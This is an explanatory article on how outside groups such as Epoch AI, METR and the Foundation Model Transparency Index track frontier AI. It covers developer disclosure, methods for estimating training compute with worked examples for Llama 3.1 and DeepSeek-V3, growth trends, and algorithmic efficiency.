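# Public tracking of frontier AI: compute, training data and capabilities

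## What outsiders try to measure, and why they have to estimate it

Public tracking of frontier AI is the effort to measure the most advanced AI models from outside the companies that build them. Nonprofits, universities, think tanks, a few commercial firms and some government bodies take part. They track compute, which is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model; the data the model learns from; and its capabilities, meaning the tasks it can do. Developers have records of the compute and data but usually keep them private. Capabilities are easier to measure because anyone with access to a released model can test it, though choosing the tests and interpreting the scores is still hard.

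### Compute, data and capabilities

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single arithmetic step on numbers that may have a decimal point, such as adding 3.20 and 4.75. According to Our World in Data, a nonprofit publisher of statistics, the highest estimate for any model in December 2026 was about 940 septillion (9.4 × 10²⁶) FLOP, for the training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A person doing one sum a second would need roughly two billion times the present age of the universe to do that many. FLOP is a total number of operations, while FLOP/s, which chip makers quote for their products, is the number performed per second.

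Counting the operations used to train a model requires conventions. The figures come from a database kept by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, and Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* sets out the database's rules. The total covers both the main training run and later fine-tuning. A combined multiply-and-add counts as two operations. Low-precision and high-precision operations count equally, though chips perform low-precision ones faster, so two models with equal totals may have needed quite different amounts of chip time.

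A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. A taxi fare with a fixed charge and a rate per kilometre has two parameters, and a passenger with enough receipts could work out both. In 2026, the United Nations University noted that the reported parameter count of the largest AI models had stayed near a trillion for three years. Outside estimates of training compute kept rising over that period. The plateau may reflect what companies report more than how large their models are, since companies that stopped publishing the number could have gone well past a trillion.

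Text for training comes in tokens, pieces that average about three quarters of an English word. A 90,000-word novel is some 120,000 tokens.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as the theory paper in a driving test. MMLU, for years a standard benchmark for language models, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 answered 86.4% of them correctly and its predecessor GPT-3.5 answered 70.0%.

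"Frontier model" loosely means a model among the most advanced of its time. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines it more strictly as a model that was in the top ten by training compute when it was released. A model still counts as frontier after others surpass it. Models whose training compute can't be estimated can't be ranked, so a very capable model may be missing from the frontier list simply because its developer disclosed no details.

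Compute and data are inputs, which a developer buys, collects or makes before there is a model to test. Capability is the output. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, concedes that asking for compute figures looks like an odd priority. Bachler (2026), in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, argues for it with Ritchie and Esteban Ortiz-Ospina on the basis of where progress comes from. Models improve because companies use more compute and because researchers find better methods, or "know-how". More compute requires chip factories, power plants and grid connections, which take years to build, while know-how doesn't face the same delays. Capability scores alone can't show which of the two produced most of the recent gains. This matters because physical shortages could slow progress if it came mostly from compute, but capabilities could keep jumping with little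 warning if it came mostly from know-how.

Nor can compute stand in for capability, although the two are closely linked. OpenAI's work on GPT-4 shows how far the link goes. A model's loss is a measure of how badly it predicts the next token in text, and researchers often find that it follows a curve of the form

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

where C is training compute, b is negative, so that loss falls as compute rises, and c is a floor that no amount of compute removes. OpenAI fitted this curve to smaller models, some with a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately soon after its training began. It also predicted, from models with at most a thousandth of the compute, how often GPT-4 would solve most of the problems in a set of programming exercises. Other skills did not behave. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones,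 and then GPT-4 reversed the trend. An outsider who knew the compute exactly would still have had to run the test.

### What developers withhold

OpenAI published the GPT-4 Technical Report in March 2023. The report gives detailed exam results, including for sommelier theory tests, but almost no information about the inputs to training. OpenAI declined to disclose the model's size, hardware, training compute or dataset construction, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". The loss curve charts show training compute only on a scale where GPT-4 equals 1. A reader can learn that a small model used a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, but not how much compute either model used.

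The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard that researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT compile, measures how common such silence is. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other products are built on.) The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth a point. Two team members scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time; they settled the other 138 cases by discussion. Each company then saw its draft score and could dispute it or publish more information, which added nearly ten points on average.

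One indicator is whether the developer discloses the size of its training data. A single significant figure is enough, such as "4 trillion tokens". Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), the score sheet for GPT-4 in the previous edition, gives a zero for this indicator, with only the sentence from OpenAI's report as justification. Under the 2025 rules, a company can often also earn a point by explaining that it lacks the information and naming the party that has it.

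The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. The last two scores are not directly comparable, because Wan and colleagues replaced 55 indicators with new ones, altered 36 and kept only 9, and they deliberately made several stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time, all of which did badly. The nine companies that appear in both editions average about 49 in the new one. Companies also cooperated less. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM, 2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%.

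Some of the decline is still real, because some companies stopped disclosing specific information. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported training compute of 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model.

The averages by topic matter more for tracking than the headline score. The table shows the share of available points that companies earned, with three leading developers listed separately.

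| Topic | All 13 companies | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of training data (size, languages, subject mix) | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Usage data | 25% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Compute | 26% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Impact | 29% | 29% | 29% | 14% |
| How the developer acquired its data | 31% | 25% | 33% | 8% |
| Capabilities | 40% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Release process | 69% | 75% | 88% | 63% |

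Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed the compute of their final training run, and both were far from the frontier. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at 10 million dollars, and Writer put the cost of its own model at 7 to 8 million. Wan and colleagues observe that the models with the highest outside estimates of compute come from the developers that disclose least. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability test results, but none disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data. Readers would need that information to tell whether a model had learned a skill or memorised the answers.

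The 2025 edition covers models that were current in May 2025, but more recent evidence supports the same conclusion. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the most capable models are now the least transparent. In December 2026, Ritchie found no company-reported compute figure for any model on a timeline of leading models, and almost none of those from the past year had even a rough outside estimate. By Our World in Data's count, about half of the 1,102 models that Epoch AI classes as notable have no compute figure.

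When a developer releases a model's weights, which are its parameters in downloadable form, anyone can count the parameters, but the weights do not show what data the developer trained it on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with a full data recipe.

So outsiders estimate compute from chip counts, training times, model sizes and whatever else developers reveal. Bachler warns that the results can be off by a factor of 30 or more. Estimates this rough can still show growth over decades, because compute has risen by many factors of a thousand, but they are nearly useless for ranking two models from the same year.

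### Who does the tracking

A handful of organisations produce most of the public figures.

- Epoch AI, founded in 2021, publishes free databases of more than 3,200 AI models and of benchmark scores, data centres, chip sales and AI companies.
- METR, a nonprofit whose name stands for Model Evaluation & Threat Research, publishes "time horizons", the length of task in skilled human time that a model completes half the time, along with assessments of AI companies.
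- The Stanford AI Index, which Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) describes as running since 2017, is a yearly report on research, capabilities, the economy, policy and public opinion.
- Artificial Analysis, a commercial firm, publishes an Intelligence Index that the press reads as a league table; when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on it in November 2026, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reported that the frontier had changed hands.
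- The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, or CSET, publishes policy research, including proposals for standard tools with which companies could account for the compute they use.
- RAND, an American policy research nonprofit, publishes studies of AI and national security, for example on protecting model weights from theft.
- Government institutes, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models, sometimes before release, and publish part of what they find.

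Some of these sources draw on the same data. Our World in Data's compute charts use Epoch AI's data, and Wan and colleagues relied on Epoch AI's estimates to determine which models were largest. If a newspaper cites one source and a ministry cites another, both may be relying on the same estimate.

### Four levels of influence

Trackers say their work informs policy and can usually point to a citation, but a citation is weak evidence that the work changed a decision. A hypothetical case helps separate four levels of influence. Suppose a ministry is drafting a rule that requires owners of large data centres to report them, and a nonprofit has published a count of such sites.

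1. Cited: the ministry's background paper gives the nonprofit's count in a footnote.
2. Consulted: officials invite the nonprofit's researchers to a meeting and ask them how to define a large site.
3. Adopted: the final rule covers sites above 100 megawatts, the definition that the nonprofit had proposed.
4. Decisive: an earlier draft had set the line at 300 megawatts, officials saw from the count that this would catch only two sites, and they lowered it for that reason. Without the count, the rule would have stayed at 300.

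Public documents can often settle the first three levels. The fourth is a claim about what would have happened otherwise, so it needs evidence such as successive drafts, an internal memo, or the word of an official with no stake in flattering the nonprofit. Adoption can easily be mistaken for it. If two industry groups had also asked for 100 megawatts, for example, the ministry might have chosen that figure without the count. The levels also need not come in order, since an official can copy a definition from a website without speaking to the people who wrote it.

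## How a model's training compute is estimated

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its model database, ranks the evidence for training compute by preference: a total published by the developer, then a count of operations based on the model's size and the amount of training data, then a calculation from the number of chips and how long they ran. If the developer has disclosed none of this, benchmark scores can give a rough estimate.

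### Counting the operations

Meta published a total for Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives it as 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. (Post-training is any later training, for example to make the model follow instructions.) Even a developer's total is normally calculated rather than measured. Software tools can count operations, but they often gave wrong answers for training when Epoch AI tried them for *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. Developers who report a total seldom explain how they arrived at it, according to *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025).

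For a language model the calculation is short:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of 6 comes from the two parts of a training step. In the forward pass, the model takes in a token and predicts the next one. The chip multiplies each parameter by one number and adds the product to a running sum, so each parameter requires two operations. A layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs has a million parameters and needs about two million operations per token.

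In the backward pass, the training software works out how to change the parameters to reduce the error. For each layer, it calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and on the layer's inputs. It needs the second result to correct the layer before. Each of these two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds four operations per parameter, for a total of six. If a developer trains on the same data twice, the tokens count twice.

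For Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, the rule gives 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which rounds to the figure Meta reported. Meta may well have used the same rule, in which case the match is not evidence that the rule is accurate. A detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues is a better test. It comes to 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the simple figure is about 6% too low. Most of what the rule leaves out is attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the others in a text. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer.

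OpenAI also left attention out of its compute estimates in the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), on the grounds that it typically took less than 10% of the total. The rule would be less accurate if developers trained mainly on texts of 100,000 tokens or more. Only about 5% of Llama 3.1 405B's training involved texts that long.

A bigger mistake is possible with mixture-of-experts models, which consist partly of many separate subnetworks, or "experts". Each token passes through only a few experts. The parameters it skips add no compute, so the rule must count only the active ones. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active per token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Using the larger number would overstate the compute 18-fold. With that adjustment, the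 rule is still standard practice. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses it to compare a range of small open models.

### Chips, time and utilisation

The hardware method needs no knowledge of the model at all:

training compute ≈ chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips, and because some calculations can't begin until others have finished. Epoch AI puts utilisation at 30 to 50% for most large runs, while Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60%.

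An estimator may have to assume several values that the developer did not disclose, as Epoch AI did for ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI built in 2020. OpenAI disclosed that training the largest version took roughly 2,500 V100-days (a V100-day is one Nvidia V100 chip running for a day), but not the number format, which affects the chip's peak speed. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers because a large company would probably have used them by then. Nvidia's data sheet gives a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s for that format. Epoch AI then chose a utilisation of 30%, at the low end, because the V100 reaches its full 16-bit speed only if the model's design suits it.

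2,500 days × 86,400 s × 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

At 50% utilisation, the estimate would have been 1.35 × 10²². This sensitivity to the assumed utilisation is the main reason to prefer counting operations where possible. Developers rarely publish their utilisation, and in an Epoch AI analysis of what drives compute growth, only 22 models had a figure for it.

The hardware method provides an independent check on Meta's compute figure for Llama 3.1 405B, which the counting rule could not. Training took 30.84 million chip-hours, according to the blogger Simon Willison. Meta used Nvidia H100 chips, which have a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At 30 to 50% utilisation, that works out to between 3.3 × 10²⁵ and 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta's figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ falls within that range and implies a utilisation of about 35%, which is ordinary.

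### DeepSeek-V3 both ways

DeepSeek published enough about DeepSeek-V3 for outsiders to use both methods in full. It pretrained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower connections but the same 16-bit peak. Pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 and post-training took 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million.

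| Method | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Counting rule | 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Hardware, 30% utilisation | 2.664 million hours × 3,600 s × 989 × 10¹² × 0.3 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Hardware, 40% utilisation | the same × 0.4 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Hardware, 50% utilisation | the same × 0.5 | 4.7 × 10²⁴ |

With a middling guess for utilisation, the two methods differ by about 15%. But a typical utilisation rate is useful only with the peak speed it was measured against. DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak is higher. When some commentators accused DeepSeek of understating its costs, Epoch AI checked the figures against an 8-bit peak of 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and found a utilisation of only 23%. It concluded that the reported chip-hours were, if anything, high for a model of this design. An estimator who assumed the customary 40% of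 that peak would have arrived at 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1.75 times the count.

DeepSeek later published its own figures in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025). The paper reports that training took about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 222 billion under the counting rule. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, the reported figure comes to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The paper also reports that each chip ran at 385 trillion FLOP/s, or 38.94% of the 16-bit peak. Multiplying that speed by the chip-hours also gives 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

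This second match is not independent evidence, because DeepSeek's utilisation figure is itself an operation count divided by time. The cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At 250 billion operations per token, spread over 2,048 chips, that comes to 385 trillion FLOP/s per chip. The utilisation figure also depends on a convention about how to count attention, and under the alternative convention it is 43.73%. The daily token count does support the chip-hours, because at that rate 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours, almost exactly what DeepSeek had reported.

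The two methods also agree fairly closely on models other than DeepSeek-V3. Erben and colleagues compared them on 23 models and found an average difference of about 1.4 times. In an earlier comparison of a few models, Epoch AI found no difference larger than 1.7 times. Both comparisons could only include models whose developers disclosed enough to try both methods, so they provide little evidence about more secretive developers' models. The comparisons are also not fully independent, because the 23 models came from Epoch AI's database, which two of Erben's three co-authors, Lennart Heim and Jaime Sevilla, had helped to build.

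### Working back from benchmark scores

If a developer discloses neither a model's size nor the hardware used to train it, Epoch AI can still estimate training compute from the model's benchmark scores, because models trained with more compute tend to score higher. It collects models whose compute and scores are both known, and for each benchmark it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute. It then finds the amount of compute at which the curve reaches the score of the model in question. Using many benchmarks makes the estimate more stable. Epoch AI also checks that the estimate stays similar when it leaves some scores out, and combines it with anything known about the computing power available to the developer.

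Estimating compute from benchmark scores can mislead because developers differ in how much they get out of their compute. DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.5 on MMLU, and Llama 3.1 405B scored 87.3 or 88.6, depending on how Meta posed the questions. If DeepSeek had disclosed nothing, someone judging its compute from Meta's model on that one test would have guessed about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 11 times too high. Epoch AI tries to limit such errors by fitting the curves to models of similar efficiency. For the leading models of 2024, it used only models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family. That helps, but outsiders don't know how efficient a secretive developer is.

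Compute estimates based on benchmark scores also can't be used to study how scores depend on compute. Suppose ten models with known compute give a curve on which a score of 70% corresponds to 10²⁵ FLOP. An eleventh model scores 70%, but its developer doesn't disclose its compute, so a tracker uses the curve to estimate 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer had actually found better methods and needed only 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If a researcher later plots all eleven models, the new one will fall exactly on the curve because its compute was estimated from the curve. The link between compute and scores will look tighter than it is, and the data won't show the improvement in methods.

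Epoch AI therefore tells users to exclude these estimates from any analysis of benchmarks and compute, and its database has a field for the estimation method that users can filter by. Erben and colleagues propose that regulators look for models that perform suspiciously well for their declared compute, which also works only if the compute figure wasn't estimated from the model's performance.

### How far off an estimate may be

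Epoch AI gives each entry one of three confidence grades. Each grade stands for an interval that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The last two columns show the interval for a model estimated at 10²⁵ FLOP and the kind of evidence that supports each grade.

| Grade | 90% interval | For an estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | within 3 times either way | 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵ | The developer reported everything, or everything but utilisation |
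| Likely | within 10 times | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ | The developer left out a detail that matters more |
| Speculative | within about 31 times | 3.2 × 10²³ to 3.1 × 10²⁶ | Chips and training time are themselves guesses |

An estimate based on a guessed utilisation can still get the top grade, because the difference between 30% and 50% changes the result by a factor of only 1.7. MedBERT, a model for medical records, is graded only "likely" because its developers reported training it for a week on a single V100, but not which number format they used or whether they used the chip's fastest circuits. These missing details could change the estimate fourfold.

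Epoch AI labels its estimate of GPT-4's training compute "speculative". OpenAI has not provided the model's size or hardware details, so Epoch relied on secondhand reports to estimate roughly which chips the company used and for how long. Erben and colleagues repeat one such report, that OpenAI used about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips. The hardware formula multiplies its terms together, so an error in any term changes the total by the same factor. If the number of chips and the training time were each too high by a factor of two, the estimate would be four times too high, even without any error in the guess at utilisation.

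The intervals are rules of thumb. An older manual, Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, defined the same three grades without numbers, by how many assumptions an estimate needed. Each grade covers a model's parameter count, dataset size and compute, and reflects whichever is least certain. A model with a solid compute figure can therefore have a poor grade because its dataset size had to be guessed.

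If two estimates graded "likely" differ by a factor of five, they don't settle which model used more compute. For a "speculative" estimate, the top of the interval is nearly a thousand times the bottom.

### What belongs in the total

Estimates also depend on which stages of training are counted, and sources differ on this. In the older manual, training compute meant pretraining plus fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller and more specialised dataset. Our World in Data still describes the totals that way. In its later documentation, Epoch AI counts pretraining, including that of any base model the developer built on, and records fine-tuning in a separate column.

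For most models up to 2024, whether post-training was counted hardly changed the compute estimate. Post-training took 0.2% of DeepSeek-V3's chip-hours, and Erben and colleagues estimate that one round of fine-tuning for Llama 3.1 405B took about 1% of its pretraining compute.

Both definitions exclude experiments and abandoned runs, which use a substantial amount of compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about 10% of its 2024 research and development compute budget on the final runs of the models it released. The shares for two Chinese companies were about 12% for Z.ai and 23% for MiniMax. A model's training compute is therefore a poor guide to how much compute its developer needed to work out how to make it.

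Reinforcement learning is harder to place. Here a model writes many answers to a problem, a program or another model grades them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Most of the work may lie in writing the answers, and few developers say how many there were. DeepSeek used this method to turn DeepSeek-V3 into a reasoning model, R1-Zero, and Epoch AI tried to reconstruct the cost:

8,000 steps × 1,024 questions × 64 answers × 4,000 tokens × 37 billion parameters × 8 operations ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP

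The last factor is 8 rather than 6 because DeepSeek-V3's form of attention takes a lot of compute when the model generates long answers. The result is nearly a fifth of the pretraining compute, which is too much to ignore. It is also uncertain, because Epoch AI found the number of steps and the length of the answers in charts in DeepSeek's paper but had to take the 1,024 questions and 64 answers from DeepSeek's earlier work. Using 512 questions, which Epoch AI also thought quite plausible, would halve the total.

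Hardware data wouldn't help much in estimating the compute used for reinforcement learning, because chips run far below their peak during it and nobody outside the developer knows how far below. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20% utilisation in their main text and 1 to 10% in their appendix.

Estimates of training compute can depend heavily on which computation is counted. The clearest example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing a move during training took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, and learning from that move took about 10¹¹ FLOP, so counting only the learning would miss more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues suggest counting any computation that changes the final model's parameters, and any that produces training material tied to the model's current state. This includes the computation used to play AlphaGo Zero's games and to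 generate a model's answers in reinforcement learning.

Synthetic data, meaning training text that an AI model wrote, mostly fails this test. Once it exists, any developer can train on it, much like human-written text, and it is hard to tell from the text which model produced it or how much compute that took. The paper would leave it out, though it acknowledges that the EU's AI Act points toward including it.

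Distillation, in which one model learns to imitate a stronger one, raises a similar problem. DeepSeek-V3 gained some of its reasoning ability from a model in DeepSeek's R1 series, but the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP estimated above excludes the compute used to train that teacher model. Erben and colleagues would count the operations the teacher performs to produce signals for a particular student, but not the compute used to train the teacher, because they see no reliable way to determine how much of it carries over to the student.

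## What the record of training compute shows and misses

Epoch AI collects its estimates in a database of AI models going back to 1950, which held more than 3,700 entries in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. To be included, a model must be reliably documented, be able to learn, and have been trained. Epoch AI includes the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first neural learning machines, but leaves out a theoretical work on the same kind of system because it doesn't describe a trained model.

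Most trend lines use only the 1,128 entries that Epoch AI marks as notable. A model qualifies if it meets any one of these conditions:

- More than 5,000 publications cite it.
- Its training cost over 1 million dollars (at 2023 prices) and at least 1% as much as the most expensive model so far.
- More than a million people use it each month.
- It was the best model of its time at a task of genuine interest, usually according to a benchmark.
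- It was about as important in the history of AI as models that meet the other conditions.
- Epoch AI's staff judge it to be just as notable for some other reason.

Epoch AI has compute figures for 1,429 models, or 38% of its database. Coverage is thin before 2010. The rules also vary between Epoch AI's pages. The guide to the database's fields defines the frontier as the top five models by compute, while *AI Models* defines it as the top ten and still gives an older threshold of 1,000 citations.

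### From single estimates to a growth rate

An early and influential data series came from OpenAI's blog post *AI and Compute* (2018), which found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2017, or grew about 11.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's database began with *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues. From 98 estimates for notable models released from 2010 to 2022, it found that compute grew 4.4-fold a year. The three eras were the decades before 2010, when growth was much slower; the deep learning boom that followed; and a period from about 2016 in which a few companies trained unusually large models.

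To fit a growth rate, Epoch AI takes the logarithm of each model's training compute, plots it against the release date and finds the straight line that fits best. Suppose four models came out a year apart and took 1 × 10²³, 8 × 10²³, 2 × 10²⁴ and 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The base-10 logarithms are 23.0, 23.9, 24.3 and 25.2. The best line through them rises by 0.7 a year, and 10^0.7 is about 5, so the fitted growth is fivefold a year, although no model took exactly five times as much compute as the one before. The doubling time follows from the yearly multiple:

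12 months × log 2 ÷ log 5 = 12 × 0.301 ÷ 0.699 = 5.2 months

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) also reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The 90% interval is four- to sixfold, which means compute has doubled every 4.6 to 6 months.

One bad estimate can matter a lot in a small sample. If the last of the four figures were three times too high, the corrected growth rate would be only 3.6-fold. Over hundreds of models, such errors mostly cancel out if estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, as Epoch AI assumes. Its intervals reflect the scatter among the models, so they would not account for a consistent error, such as all the estimates for secretive developers being too low.

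Training compute varies widely even among models released at about the same time. When Epoch AI fitted a line to 428 notable models released since 2010, the release date explained 60% of the variation in the logarithm of compute. Google DeepMind's weather model FGN and xAI's Grok 4 came out within a month of each other in 2025, and Grok 4 took about 50,000 times as much compute. The fitted growth rate was 4.7-fold a year, with an interval of 4.3 to 5.2, but the headline figure on the same page is 4.4-fold. Our World in Data gives 4.3-fold for much the same group, and differences this small are not meaningful.

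Epoch AI has also split the growth in training compute into its sources, using 63 frontier models released since 2018. The number of chips per run grew about 1.7-fold a year, the length of runs 1.5-fold and the speed of each chip 1.4-fold. Runs can't keep getting longer at that rate for long. After five more years, a three-month run would become a two-year run, and the developer would be releasing a model based on two-year-old methods.

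### How the choice of models changes the rate

In 2024, Epoch AI fitted lines to several groups of models, using data up to May of that year. The doubling times in the last column follow from the rates.

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable | from 2010 | 4.1× | 3.7 to 4.6 | 5.9 months |
| Frontier (top ten) | from 2010 | 5.3× | 4.9 to 5.7 | 5.0 months |
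| Frontier, without two AlphaGo models | from 2018 | 4.2× | 3.6 to 4.9 | 5.8 months |
| Frontier, with them | from 2018 | 3.3× | 2.8 to 4.1 | 7.0 months |
| Notable language models | from June 2017 | 9.5× | 7.4 to 12.2 | 3.7 months |
| Top ten language models | from mid-2020 | 5.0× | 3.1 to 7.3 | 5.2 months |

Small differences in the yearly growth rate compound. Over ten years, growth of 4.1 times a year multiplies compute by about 1.3 million, and growth of 5.3 times a year multiplies it by about 17 million.

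Epoch AI attributes the 9.5-fold rate to language models starting small and catching up with the largest models of other kinds around 2020. After that, they could grow only as fast as the frontier, so projecting the 9.5-fold rate forward would have overestimated their growth.

Including AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, both from 2017, lowers the frontier growth rate since 2018 from 4.2 to 3.3. The two models used far more compute than others of their time, mostly to play games against themselves, so including them makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards. In Epoch AI's later table of 428 models, however, AlphaGo Zero has only 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a tenth of the figure for a Google translation system from 2016. The most likely reason is that the newer figure leaves out the games. If so, a decision about what to count as training has removed an outlier that affected the growth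 trend.

Estimates of growth in frontier training compute depend on how the frontier is defined. Any cut-off from the top five to the top twenty models gives growth of 5.1- to 5.5-fold since 2010. Sevilla and colleagues had instead selected models far above the average for their time, and that test gives only 3.7-fold on the same data.

The rule about training costs is newer than these fits and probably makes the line for notable models steeper. It admits models because they used a lot of compute, and nearly all of those are recent, since few early models cost a million dollars. The citation rule probably has the same effect, because a paper needs years to collect 5,000 citations. A modest academic model from 2025 is therefore less likely to be in the sample than an equally good one from 2015.

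In its 2024 study, Epoch AI checked its growth rates by projecting forward from GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020. At four- to fivefold growth a year, GPT-4 would have taken 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the estimate for it is 2 × 10²⁵. Extended to September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the same projection gives 1.9 × 10²⁷ to 7.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but the estimate for Astra, the highest on record, is only 9.4 × 10²⁶. The record in July 2025 was 5.0 × 10²⁶, for Grok 4, so it less than doubled in 14 months. Growth may have slowed recently without yet lowering an average that starts in 2020, or the largest recent runs may be missing from the database.

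### What is missing

The record of training compute has its worst gaps among the newest leading models, the ones readers most want figures for. If these models also used more compute than the models with estimates, the fitted growth rate is too low.

GPT-5 is one of the models missing from Epoch AI's table, even though the table runs to September 2025, a month after GPT-5's release. Epoch AI concluded in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5 very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier and is estimated to have used 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI had previously used about 100 times more compute for each new whole-numbered GPT than for the one before.

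Epoch AI attributes this to a shift toward post-training. Until 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Then they learned to train reasoning models, largely with reinforcement learning. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the new methods let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, the cost of pretraining a model falls from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training stays at $2 million. OpenAI could have applied the methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments and more training material, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. This account is Epoch AI's reconstruction, and OpenAI has not confirmed it.

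GPT-5's lower training total also doesn't mean that OpenAI used less compute to develop it. Using press reports, Epoch AI estimated that the company's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Most of that money goes to experiments, which training totals leave out.

Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large share of total training compute, and developers could then expand it only by increasing the total. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, and current estimates are that GPT-6 Astra used about 4.5 times as much. That is about 45 times GPT-4's compute, compared with the 10,000 times that two generations of growth at the old pace would have produced.

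Training totals also leave out the compute needed to run a model. This matters more for reasoning models, which often do better when they run for longer, so the same trained model can offer different levels of capability at different prices. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) fills part of this gap with estimates of the total compute that five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers. However, these estimates are for whole companies and can't be broken down by model.

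### Getting more from the same compute

Algorithmic efficiency is the performance a developer gets from a given amount of compute. It rises when researchers find better model designs, training methods or ways to select data. If efficiency triples, a developer can match an earlier model with a third of the compute, or use the same compute to train a better one.

The standard estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and MIT. They found that the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Efficiency therefore grew about 2.8-fold a year, with an interval of 1.8- to 5.3-fold.

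Comparing two models gives a similar rate. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and scored slightly higher on MMLU with about a sixth of the estimated compute, which implies that the compute needed for a given score fell 2.8-fold a year. But the agreement is partly luck, because the estimate of GPT-4's compute could be off by a factor of 30 and DeepSeek-V3 learned some of its skills from another model.

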